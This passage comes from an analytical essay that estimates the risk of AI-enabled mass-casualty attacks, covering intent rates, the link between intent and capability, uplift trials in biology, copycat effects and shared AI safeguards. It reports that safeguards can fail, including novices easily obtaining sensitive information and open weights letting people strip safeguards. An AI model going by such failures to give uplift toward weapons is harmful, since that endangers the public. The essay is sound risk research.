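These cases show that some violent people use chatbots, which we should expect when so many people do. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 39 attacks that year linked to extremism, online radicalisation or personal grievances. If a third of American adults used a chatbot in 2025 and attackers were no different from anyone else, about 13 of those attackers would have been users by coincidence. Two known cases therefore cannot show that AI increased the number of attacks, but they don't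 rule it out, because a case can be counted only after investigators search the attacker's devices and publish what they find.

### Does the rate hold from year to year?

Most measures of mass violence have fallen over the past decade, but not smoothly. Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025) reports that American mass killings peaked in 2019. The table's other terrorism figures come from the Institute for Economics & Peace, and its figures for American attacks and plots come from ISD.

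| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from terrorism worldwide | 10,882 (2015) | 5,582 |
| Deaths from terrorism in the West | 194 (2016) | 57 |
| Terrorist attacks in the West | 176 (2017) | 53 |
| Mass killings in the United States | 46 (2019) | 17 (to 2 December) |
| Extremist and grievance attacks and plots in the United States | 58 (2024) | 74 |

The counts in the last two rows moved in opposite directions in the same country. Boone reports that mass killings fell by about 24% between 2024 and 2025, while ISD's count of attacks and plots rose by 27%. Definitions matter as much as trends, since ISD counts 39 American attacks in 2025, three times the 13 terrorist incidents that the Institute for Economics & Peace counts for the same year.

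Terrorism deaths are a particularly poor guide to how many people are attempting attacks. In the West, deaths rose from 15 in 2024 to 57 in 2025, while the number of attacks rose only from 52 to 53. Two men killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, as many as had died across the West in all of 2024. The worldwide total also doesn't show how deaths have shifted between regions. The Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, accounted for less than 1% of terrorism deaths in 2007 and more than half in 2025, while deaths in Iraq fell by 99%.

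Chance explains some of the variation. Densley told Boone that mass killings are so rare that "a small change could look like a wave or a collapse". If the true average were 30 a year, chance alone would keep the count between 20 and 41 in about 95% of years. Both 46 and 17 are outside that range, so the underlying rate probably changed as well. James Alan Fox, the criminologist who manages the database, thinks the low count in 2025 is a return to normal after a spike in 2018 and 2019, and said he wouldn't bet on another fall in 2026.

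Other kinds of violence have changed more slowly but by a larger factor. By Righetti's figures, the rate of serial murder in the United States fell by about 85% between the 1980s and the early 2010s, although the police may not have identified all the recent killers. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and about half of the attackers had no link to an organised group. Righetti warns that terrorism comes in waves, partly because attackers imitate each other.

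The sharpest recent increase is in a new official category. In 2025, American prosecutors began using the label "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes that stem mainly from hatred of society and a wish for its collapse. On paper, this is the closest any government has come to counting people with destructive intent. *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (Phillips, 2025) reports that Kash Patel, the FBI director, told the Senate in September 2025 that such cases were "a large chunk" of the bureau's 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, and that cases opened had risen 300%. Patel (2026) testified to a further steady increase. *US* (IANS, 2026), a news agency report on later testimony by the bureau's deputy director, gives more than 1,474 pending cases, up about 85% that year.

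It would be a mistake to estimate the intent rate by dividing the 1,474 cases by 250 million American adults, which gives about six per million, six times the illustrative rate. The cases are investigations, not attacks, and many concern a different crime. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* reports that most of the arrests involved 764, an online network that preys on children. Arrests under the new label had risen by nearly 500%, but arrests linked to 764 had risen by only 20%. If most of the new arrests involved 764, much of the increase must have come from relabeling cases the FBI would have pursued anyway.

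Specialists disagree about whether "nihilistic violent extremism" is a useful category. Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism* calls it a "valuable stride forward", while Homeland Security Newswire's *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* argues that it covers too many kinds of people, including neo-Nazis, hackers, extortionists and mass shooters. A speaker on a podcast from the national security website Lawfare said the FBI had sometimes applied the label to people who set fire to Tesla dealerships, but that it now mostly refers to networks like 764. Because the label's meaning has changed, we can't tell from the number of cases whether intent is rising.

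The choice of trend changes the result a lot. At the illustrative rates, the yearly chance of at least one success among 1.2 billion users was 11%. If the intent rate had fallen in proportion to mass killings, which dropped from 46 to 17, that chance would be 4%. If it had quadrupled, as a 300% increase in FBI cases would suggest, the chance would be 38%.

The calculation can still work if the rate rises and falls, however. Expected successes add up from year to year, so the chance of at least one attack over a decade depends on the average rate, regardless of which years were worst. The future average is hard to know, but past swings are a modest part of that difficulty. Most of the measures above changed by a factor of between two and seven, while the plausible intent rates differ by a factor of hundreds. Finding out whether the right figure is one in a million or one in a billion would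 help far more than predicting whether it will double.

### Whether chatbots change the rate

If chatbots made people more or less violent, an intent rate measured before chatbots existed would be wrong for the people who use them. Either effect is plausible. A chatbot might calm a lonely, angry person by responding patiently, or encourage him by agreeing with everything he says.

There is more evidence about what chatbots reply than about what users do afterwards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports expert warnings that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thought, especially in people with a history of mental illness. OpenAI's own tests suggest this was a real weakness. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 27% of the time, and a later version met them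 92% of the time. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The improved model takes his fear seriously but tells him that nothing outside him can do that.

OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. The tests also concern distress and delusion, and somebody who hates other people may respond quite differently. They do not show that the later model prevents violence, but they do show that a chatbot's replies to vulnerable people can change substantially with one update, which reaches hundreds of millions of users at about the same time. A rate estimated from last year's users could be out of date for that reason alone.

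An effect large enough to matter could still be impossible to detect. Suppose chatbots raised the intent rate from 1 to 1.1 per million. Among 1.2 billion users, that would mean 120 more attempts a year. An experiment would have to follow about 1.6 billion people with chatbots and 1.6 billion without them for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

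## Whether people with the intent have the capability

Even if we knew exactly what share of people want to cause mass death, we would not know how many are dangerous, because they also need to be able to carry out an attack. Multiplying this by the share of people who are capable of an attack assumes that would-be attackers are as capable as everyone else. If they are not, the error can be much larger than any year-to-year change in violence.

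### From two averages to a number of attackers

Each of the N people in the exposed population has two labels, a and c. The label a is 1 for someone who would attempt mass destruction this year if they had the means, and c is 1 for someone able to carry an attack through. Each label is 0 otherwise. The product a × c is 1 only for a capable attacker, so the number of capable attackers is N times the average of a × c.

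The covariance of a and c measures how far the two go together. By definition it is the average of (a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c). Multiplying out the brackets shows that this equals the average of a × c minus the product of the two means, so:

capable attackers = N × (mean of a × mean of c + covariance of a and c)

The mean of a is the intent rate, and the mean of c is the share of people who are capable. Multiplying these two means keeps the first term in the brackets and drops the second, which is valid only if intent and capability are unrelated.

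Suppose that, of a billion users, 1,000 have the intent and a million (one in 1,000) have the capability. If intent and capability are unrelated, there is one capable attacker. But the two shares alone allow any number from 0 to 1,000, because the million capable users could include none of the people with the intent or all of them. The table also gives the correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

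| Share of the 1,000 who are capable | Capable attackers | Correlation of intent and capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.00003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | −0.00003 |
| 1 in 1,000 (unrelated) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.003 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.03 |

Most researchers would treat a correlation of 0.03 as no relationship, but here a correlation that small between intent and capability would mean a thousand capable attackers instead of one. No survey could measure it, because a sample of a million people would contain, on average, one person with the intent.

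The possible errors are also lopsided, since a negative link between intent and capability can remove at most one attacker from the example, while a positive link can add up to 999. If we thought it equally likely that would-be attackers have a tenth or ten times the average chance of being capable, we should expect about five capable attackers instead of one.

### Education and violence

Amodei suspects that destructive intent and skill are negatively linked, because people with the skill usually have careers to protect. The best-known research on education and terrorism found something closer to the opposite. *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) found that engineers were three to four times as common among violent Islamists with a degree as among university students in Islamic countries. Its sample for the Muslim world was a list of 404 members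 of violent groups.

An armed group might recruit engineers because it needs people who can build things. If so, we could infer little from the pattern about lone attackers, whom nobody recruits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), a summary of a talk by Hertog, suggests that how engineers think may matter more than recruitment for their skills. IMechE, the professional body for mechanical engineers, reported that the pair's research for a later book found no evidence that technical skills explain the pattern.

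Gambetta and Hertog's explanation combines mindset with relative deprivation, the frustration of people who fall short of the position they expected to reach. This is compatible with Amodei's view. He expects skilled people to hold back because they have a lot to lose, and an engineer whose career has stalled has less to lose. If both are right, the protection Amodei describes is weakest where universities train more people than the economy can employ.

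The finding does not come close to measuring the covariance between intent and capability. If would-be attackers were three or four times as likely as average to be capable, the example would have three or four capable attackers instead of one, which is a small change when the number could be as high as 1,000. An engineering degree is also not training in biology, and most members of armed groups do not want to kill as many people as possible.

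The pattern also varies with ideology and place. In their book *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog found engineers absent from left-wing extremism, where social scientists and humanities students are prominent. In their working paper *Engineers of Jihad*, they found graduates in science, engineering and medicine strongly over-represented in Islamist movements in the Muslim world, but not in the newer extremist groups in the West. A link between field of study and extremism measured in one movement may not hold in another, and is even less likely to hold among people who hate humanity in general and have no movement to join.

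People who pursued biological weapons provide more relevant evidence, but Righetti counts only 13 cases. About half of the people in those cases appear to have had a STEM degree, compared with about 9% of the people in his model who could afford an attempt. If the 13 cases came from that population, STEM graduates were about ten times as likely as others to try.

But those 13 people presumably thought they had some chance of success, and others with the same wish may never have started. Amodei makes a similar point in a footnote about the evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. If an attack requires great ability, everyone who succeeds must have it, even if ability and motive are negatively correlated overall. This would be true even if only one in 10,000 people with the intent were capable, a tenth of the average share.

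Cases of skilled insiders, such as the anthrax suspect Bruce Ivins, also cannot show how often skill and murderous intent occur together. Gambetta and Hertog's list is less open to this objection, since people don't need a degree to join an armed group. Overall, the evidence gives some support to a modest positive link between skill and violent intent among people who join violent movements. For loners who would kill on the largest scale, the evidence cannot show whether the link is positive or negative.

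### What it would take to break the link

Amodei's main claim is that AI will break the link between ability and motive. Giving everyone better tools would not be enough. If AI made every person three times as likely to succeed, both terms in the formula would triple, and would-be attackers would be as capable relative to everyone else as before. The link weakens only if AI helps the least capable people most.

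Righetti's model assumes a positive link between intent and capability. On his rounded figures for today, would-be attackers are 4.7 times as capable as the average person in the model, and this link accounts for almost four fifths of the expected attacks. In his scenario with AI assistance, people without PhDs gain proportionally more than people with them, and the ratio falls from 4.7 to 2.0. Attacks still become eight times as frequent, because average capability rises about ninefold and more people try.

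Amodei and Righetti disagree about how destructive intent and capability are linked. If the link is negative, as Amodei thinks, AI removes a protection by levelling capability, and the risk grows faster than average capability. If the link is positive, the risk grows more slowly than average capability, unless making attacks easier also creates more intent. The risk rises in both cases, and the size of the increase depends mostly on how much AI helps people who start with little skill.

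### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on that comes from the trial whose result surprised the forecasters. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 to complete basic laboratory tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

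Only four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. One more success in the chatbot group would have made the two rates almost equal. The ratio of the chatbot group's rate to the other group's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is consistent with chatbots greatly reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them.

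The trial was too small for such a low success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the chatbot group. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, though it is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into experts.

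The results for partial progress favour the chatbots. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the tasks, more people reached the step with a chatbot than without one. Pooling all the data in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

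Amodei reported that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas. For a typical laboratory task, the trial's results are consistent with a doubling but make a tripling unlikely. Small gains can also build up when an attack takes many steps, as the chain model showed. If AI separately made success at each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely, the chance of completing all three would be 2.9 times as high. Yet the statistical model estimates that the chance of completing the three core tasks was only 1.32 times as high. One likely reason is that the same able people tend to pass every task, so helping with each one adds less.

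Novices who scored higher on a reasoning test did better at growing cells, and their advantage was about the same size with or without chatbots. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of chatbots depended on reasoning ability or on prior experience with biology or chatbots. We would expect this if AI helped everyone by a similar factor and left the link between intent and capability intact. But these tests covered one task and included only novices, so they could not show whether AI closes the gap between a novice and a virologist.

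The trial may overstate what an attacker could get from AI now, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set anything up or join the stages together, all of which an attacker would have to do. It may also understate it, because the models were from mid-2025 and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is also not independent of the risk model, since Righetti is one of the trial's senior authors. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

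*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different effect of AI on novices, because the study took place entirely on computers. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Experts had also taken four of the tests, and novices with chatbots beat them on three, but the experts had no chatbots and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

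So in mid-2025, AI could bring novices much closer to experts in knowledge but helped much less with practical skill. Neither study tested a model released in 2026, and both found that people weren't using the models they had to full effect. Zhang and colleagues report that chatbots alone often outscored the novices using them, so novices could improve just by relying on the chatbot more, without any advance in AI. Nearly 90% of the participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, although answering a test question is very different from carrying out an attack.

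### Patience and taste

Even if AI did make everyone capable of an attack, people with the motive might not carry one out. Amodei considers this the best objection to his argument and has rarely seen anyone raise it. He concedes that most individual attackers are disturbed people who behave unpredictably, and that they may not choose an attack just because it is possible. A disease could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The work might also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

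He replies that the motives of disturbed loners can change for any reason or none, and that some attackers have already used chatbots, though not for biology. He adds that terrorists with an ideology are also a danger, and that they will often spend a great deal of time and effort, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. He also argues that advances in biology may one day allow more selective attacks, which would weaken the point about aiming and give some people a new motive.

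The evidence on patience partly supports the objection, although real plots suggest slightly more persistence than Righetti's assumption that 8% of those who put in a month would last a year. In the bomb plots and biological cases he reviewed, roughly half of the attackers planned for three months, and between 5% and 45% planned for a year. He also cites research in which lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. The figure for lone attackers may overstate their patience, because much of that time may have passed with nothing happening and loners are harder to catch.

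AI could make impatience less of an obstacle by speeding up the work. On Righetti's figures, cutting a one-year project to three months would quadruple the number of people who lasted long enough to finish. It is less clear that AI would make people more persistent. In the laboratory trial, 64 of the 77 people with chatbots attended nearly every session, as did 64 of the 76 without them. Hong and colleagues also found similar levels of frustration in the two groups. However, the participants were paid by the hour, unlike an attacker.

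Organised terrorists have been patient but also conservative. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 2001 hijackings because of its scale and complexity. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax before it turned to sarin. Both groups kept going for years, which fits Amodei's reply, but the cases also show organisations preferring weapons they could rely on. The cult's switch is also worrying because it gave up on biology when that proved too hard, and AI might remove that obstacle.

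Killers' taste in methods may be the better protection, but it can change quickly. In another footnote, Amodei writes that murderers copy one another's methods. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common later, and he knows of no technological change that explains the shift. This supports his claim that motives can change for no clear reason, and it counts against the idea that people take up a method of killing as soon as it becomes easy.

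As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 people wish for mass death, and AI raises the number capable of causing it from one to all 1,000. If 8% are patient enough and one in 100 of those would choose a disease, the expected number of attackers rises from 0.0008 to 0.8. Patience and choice of method greatly reduce the risk, but they would have done so before AI too, so they don't change the thousandfold increase.

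The discounts for patience and choice of weapon also apply only once. A strict intent rate counts only people who would make a real attempt, so it already excludes those who are impatient or would rather use a gun. A rate taken from polls or mass shootings needs these discounts, but applying them to a strict rate would understate the risk. Amodei's reply that the motive needs to appear only once does not settle how large the discount should be. Only a discount of more than a thousandfold would bring the 1,000 back below the one person who was capable before AI.

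### Whether easier means raise intent

So far the calculation has kept intent fixed while capability changes. But people may be more willing to try something that looks likely to work, so AI could raise both factors. Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate for people without PhDs in his scenario with AI, and suggests that future work link the two factors formally.

In a simple model, multiplying the chance of success by m also multiplies the intent rate by m^b, where b is how strongly intent responds to capability. The number of successful attacks then grows by a factor of m^(1+b). A tenfold gain in capability produces ten times as many successful attacks if b is 0, and a hundred times as many if b is 1.

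In Righetti's scenario, STEM graduates become eleven times as likely to manage the laboratory work and twice as likely to try, which implies a b of about 0.3. He estimates that PhDs today are about 40 times as likely as STEM graduates to get through both the laboratory work and the practical obstacles, and ten times as likely to try, which implies a stronger response, with a b of about 0.6. If people without PhDs responded to AI that strongly, STEM graduates would become more than four times as likely to try, instead of twice as likely, and the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 2.7%, about double the 1.4% from his rounded figures.

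The higher figure probably overstates the effect, because PhDs differ from other people in more than ability. Righetti gave them a higher rate partly because biologists are more aware that such weapons exist, and a chatbot that made a task easier would not necessarily give anyone the idea.

The little direct evidence available is mixed. According to Righetti, many people attribute the absence of successful attacks with infectious diseases to their difficulty, which suggests that some would-be attackers would try if the work became easier. But COVID-19 showed the world how much damage a new disease can do, and it does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda think more about biological weapons. Awareness alone does not seem to have created intent in those groups, though the pandemic did not make an attack easier.

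A would-be attacker also has to decide whether to start before knowing how much AI helps, so the decision depends on how easy the work looks. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, people without chatbots became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them, while people with chatbots became less convinced that theirs had helped. Those with chatbots were more likely to start the tasks but no more likely to complete the core sequence. If attackers behave the same way, AI could increase attempts well before it increases successes.

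## Whether attempts are independent

The formula for the chance of at least one attempt is valid only if attempts are independent. If they are not, it can be badly wrong even when the expected number of attempts is right.

The expected number of attempts is the sum of everyone's probabilities, so it does not depend on whether the attempts are independent. Ten million people with an average probability of one in a million give 10 expected attempts, even if some copy others. The chance of at least one attempt is 99.995% if the attempts are independent, but it could be only 10% if they are correlated, with the same expected number.

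### Not knowing the rate

If researchers see a 10% chance that the intent rate is ten in a million and a 90% chance that it is zero, the average rate is still one in a million, and ten million people still give 10 expected attempts. But attempts happen only if the rate is ten in a million, in which case about 100 people try, so the chance of at least one attempt is 10%.

The attempts in this example are dependent because we are uncertain about a rate that applies to everyone, even though nobody influences anybody else. If one person makes an attempt, we learn that the rate is ten in a million, and our estimate of the chance that any other person will make one rises tenfold.

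A result called Jensen's inequality shows that this kind of uncertainty can never raise the chance of at least one attempt. If the true rate is r, the chance that nobody among N people makes an attempt is close to e^(−Nr). Plotted against r, this is a curve that falls steeply and then flattens out. Jensen's inequality says that for any curve that bends upwards in this way, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average:

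average of e^(−Nr) ≥ e^(−N × average r)

In the example, the chance of no attempts is 100% if the rate is zero and almost 0% if it is ten in a million. The first rate has a 90% probability and the second 10%, so the overall chance of no attempts is 90%. If the rate were instead fixed at the average, one in a million, the chance would be only about one in 22,000.

The gap is also large for less extreme beliefs. Someone might think three of the rates discussed earlier are equally likely: one in a million, Righetti's 0.03 per million for science graduates, and the 0.001 per million in his appendix. For ten million people, the average of these rates gives 3.4 expected attempts and a 97% chance of at least one. Calculating the chance of at least one attempt at each rate and then averaging the three results gives 42%.

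The error is negligible when even the highest plausible rate predicts few attempts. For ten thousand people with the same three possible rates, both methods give 0.34%. So the formula is most misleading when it multiplies an uncertain rate by a very large population and gives a probability near 100%.

The rate can also change for everybody at once. The criminologist James Alan Fox writes in Northeastern University's *There's no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real* that American mass killings fell by 60% in two years. Someone who knew this year's rate exactly would still be uncertain about next year's, and any error in their forecast would again apply to the whole population.

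### Differences between people

Differences between people, by contrast, make at least one attempt more likely for the same average risk. The chance that nobody makes an attempt is the product of each person's chance of refraining. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal, so any differences between people lower the chance that nobody makes an attempt.

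For example, if two people have an average probability of 50% of making an attempt, the expected number of attempts is one. If each has a probability of 50%, the chance that neither acts is 25%. If one is certain to act and the other never will, that chance is zero. The table shows the same effect in other groups that also have one expected attempt.

| Who might make an attempt | Chance of at least one attempt |
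|---|---|
| A million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance | 63.2% |
| 100 people, each with a 1% chance | 63.4% |
| 10 people, each with a 10% chance | 65.1% |
| 2 people, each with a 50% chance | 75% |
| 1 person who is certain to act | 100% |

Differences in how likely people are to act have a negligible effect on the chance of at least one attempt unless a few people are individually quite likely to act. Righetti gave biology PhDs a rate of 0.3 per million, thirty times that of the general public. Differences that small change that chance by far less than one in a million. They matter much more for the expected number of successes, because the people most likely to try may also be the most capable.

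### Sotos's remark about averages

Sotos assumed that everyone with the means to end civilisation had the same yearly probability P of doing so. He also considered letting P vary around an average. He concluded that variation would always shorten survival, "because of the positive exponent" in his formula, and that his gloomy results were therefore the best case for any given average P.

In Sotos's example, one person is certain to use the weapon, so civilisation ends at once, however peaceful everybody else is. With 1,000 people and an average P of one in a thousand, civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving the year if they are all alike, and no chance if one of them is certain to act and the rest never will. Because P varies between people here, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means applies, and Sotos is right.

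The remark is wrong if the spread represents uncertainty about a single P that everyone shares. His formula for the chance of surviving y years with E people is (1 − P)^(Ey). He cites the exponent as his reason, but when the exponent is greater than 1, this curve bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, an uncertain P then gives a higher average chance of survival than a P fixed at its mean, which is the opposite of his conclusion.

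A million people with a P of one in a billion give a median survival time of about 700 years. If P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a billion, its average is unchanged but the median rises to about 1,160 years. If P has a 10% chance of being ten in a billion and a 90% chance of being zero, there is no median, because civilisation has a 90% chance of never ending this way. Sotos's figures are therefore the worst case for this kind of uncertainty, where P varies but its average stays the same.

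Sotos wrote of assigning probability distributions to E and P, which sounds more like describing uncertainty than differences between people, but his example is about one unusual person. That example depends on knowing that the person exists. If there were a 10% chance that one determined attacker existed and nobody else would ever act, the chance of an attack would be 10%. Since nobody knows how many such people there are, shared uncertainty probably matters much more than differences between people.

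### Imitation

Attempts are also dependent if one inspires another. Suppose each attempt inspires an average of 0.3 more, and those inspire others at the same rate. One original attempt then results in an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43 attempts, including itself.

If the expected total is 1, only 0.7 of it can consist of original attempts. Imitators need someone to imitate, so the chance of at least one attempt is just the chance of at least one original:

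1 − e^(−0.7) = 50%

Without imitation, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63%. With imitation, attempts come in clusters, and the chance of five or more rises from 0.4% to 3.2%.

This comparison holds the expected total fixed, which is right if the intent rate comes from a record of past attacks. That record already includes imitators, so adding more for copycats would count them twice. If the rate counts only people who would act without an example, imitation doesn't change the chance of at least one attempt, but it raises the expected total by 43%.

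A crackdown after an attempt would have the reverse effect. If every attempt led the police to stop the next few, attempts would be more evenly spaced, and at least one attempt would be more likely for the same expected number. In practice a crackdown would also lower the expected number.

### What mass shootings show

Nobody can measure imitation among people attempting mass destruction, because there have been too few attempts. Researchers have studied mass shootings instead, and they disagree.

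Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, fitted a model in which each incident raises the chance of another by an amount that fades with time, while the underlying rate can change slowly. From 176 American mass killings with firearms between 2006 and 2013, each with at least four deaths, they estimated that each one prompted 0.30 more, with a plausible range of 0.12 to 0.56. The effect lasted 13 days on average. For 188 school shootings, the estimate was 0.22.

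They found no significant contagion in shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational. But the estimate for these shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for deadlier ones, and its range of 0 to 0.62 is too wide to show that smaller shootings are less contagious. If there is a difference, news coverage could explain it, since The Trace (2023) reports that most mass shootings receive little or no national attention. Incidents close together in time were also no closer together on the map than other incidents, as we would expect if national news spread the idea.

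In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek compared the same data with 500 sets of random dates to see how much clustering chance alone would produce. They found no evidence of contagion within 14 days, either overall or when they compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention. They did not rule out copying over a longer period.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez showed in their reply, *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (2018), that a 14-day window is a poor test. If killings happened at random, 69% would fall within 14 days of the previous one, compared with 71% if the contagion model were right. These figures are close because contagion adds killings in the first few days and leaves fewer in the following week. When they looked at the gaps day by day, the contagion model fitted clearly better than the random one,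 both for the original killings and for 102 later ones that neither side had used.

The criticism of the 14-day test is convincing, but a better fit than random dates does not prove imitation. If the underlying rate rose for everybody for a few weeks, for any reason, killings would cluster in the same way. The model allows for slow changes in the rate, but it would probably miss a rise that brief.

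The same problem is more serious in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021). Boyd and Molyneux estimated from the data how quickly contagion fades, and estimated that each shooting prompted between 0.46 and 0.90 more, depending on which of four databases they used. In the database with the highest figure, 77% of the effect came more than two weeks after the original shooting. They think earlier work missed this delayed effect. But they assumed that the background rate never changes, so their model could count a gradual rise in shootings as imitation. They acknowledge that a changing background rate might fit better.

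Another test points towards independence. In *Random Acts of Violence?* (2017), Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson examined 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016. Within categories such as family killings or public killings, the timing appeared to be memoryless, meaning that a recent killing doesn't help predict when the next will come.

Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, call the evidence for short-term contagion mixed. They report that Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025), in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion*, found no prominent effect in public mass killings, but some signs of a subtle one. Diouane and Silver modeled 200 public shootings since 1966 to estimate whether a gunman's death or survival influences what happens to later gunmen. Their largest estimate was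 that each shooting whose perpetrator survived prompted 0.34 shootings in which the perpetrator died at the scene, with a range of 0.09 to 0.81. Their model did not allow zero or negative effects, so its estimates would be above zero even if there were no contagion.

Studies of individual attackers give clearer evidence of copying. Diouane and Silver cite research on mass shooters who modelled themselves on a particular predecessor. Nearly 80% of them struck more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. A test for clusters within two weeks cannot detect copying that slow. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on media exposure and violence, reconciles the two kinds of study by noting that they measure different things. Some attackers can copy others without any measurable change in the overall rate.

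The next table converts the estimates into the chance of at least one attempt when the expected total is 1.

| Source of the estimate | Further attempts prompted by each one | Chance of at least one | Average cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contagion | 0 | 63% | 1 |
| Towers and colleagues, school shootings | 0.22 | 54% | 1.3 |
| Towers and colleagues, mass killings with firearms | 0.30 | 50% | 1.4 |
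| Boyd and Molyneux, lowest of four databases | 0.46 | 42% | 1.9 |
| Boyd and Molyneux, highest of four databases | 0.90 | 10% | 10 |

These numbers may not apply to mass destruction. Someone who already owns a gun can act within 13 days of seeing a shooting on the news, but an attack that takes months to prepare cannot follow another so quickly. Diouane and Silver make a similar point about mass shootings, which often need long planning. Imitations of a major attack would more likely be spread over years.

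One reason to expect more imitation is that many would-be mass killers lack ability, so a successful attack could encourage them by showing that it can be done. *When severe violence becomes a script* reports the criminologist Ray Surette's conclusion that copycat crime is more common where the media supply usable instructions, and rarer in violence that expresses a feeling, where the limit is motivation. If AI also shortened the preparation, the imitators would attack closer together in time.

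### Safeguards that everyone shares

Attempts by people who have never heard of each other are still linked if they use the same AI system. A few companies supply most of the leading models, and each company applies its safeguards and monitoring to all its users. Safeguards that stop nearly everyone may therefore stop nobody once someone finds a way around them and it spreads.

The earlier calculation assumed that each of 1,200 attempts a year had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of success. Suppose instead that one AI system is the only source of help, and that its safeguards have a 99% chance of holding all year. If they hold, no attempt succeeds, and if they fail, one attempt in a hundred does. The average success rate is still one in ten thousand, so the expected number of successes remains 0.12. But the chance of at least one success falls from 11% to 1%, and a year in which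 the safeguards fail has an average of 12 successes.

With several systems, the result depends on whether attackers can switch between them. The table assumes that each system's safeguards have a separate 1% chance of failing in a year.

| Source of help | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one | Average number if any succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared safeguards | 0.12 | 11% | 1.1 |
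| One system | 0.12 | 1% | 12 |
| Ten systems, attackers never switch | 0.12 | 7% | 1.8 |
| Ten systems, attackers switch to any that fails | 1.15 | 10% | 12 |

If attackers cannot switch between systems, having ten systems only spreads the same risk more evenly. If they can, a failure in any one system helps all 1,200 of them, and the expected number of successes rises almost tenfold. Dependence alone would not change that number. Hendrycks and colleagues had this danger in mind when they argued that the outcome may depend on the least cautious developer.

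The expected number of successes also depends on how long a failure lasts. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair a flaw for every user at once. If it did so within a month, the failure in the example would allow an average of one success instead of 12. But when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. Nobody can recall those copies, so if the model turns out to be dangerous, the failure lasts as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

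Real safeguards can fail partially. In the study of novices by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information, which looks more like routine failure than a rare general failure. If half of the 0.12 expected successes came from routine failures and half from a 1% chance of general failure, the chance of at least one success would be about 7%. Even if safeguards failed, attackers would face separate obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. Shared safeguards therefore make successes partly dependent on one another, but nobody knows how strongly.

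### When clustering makes the harm worse

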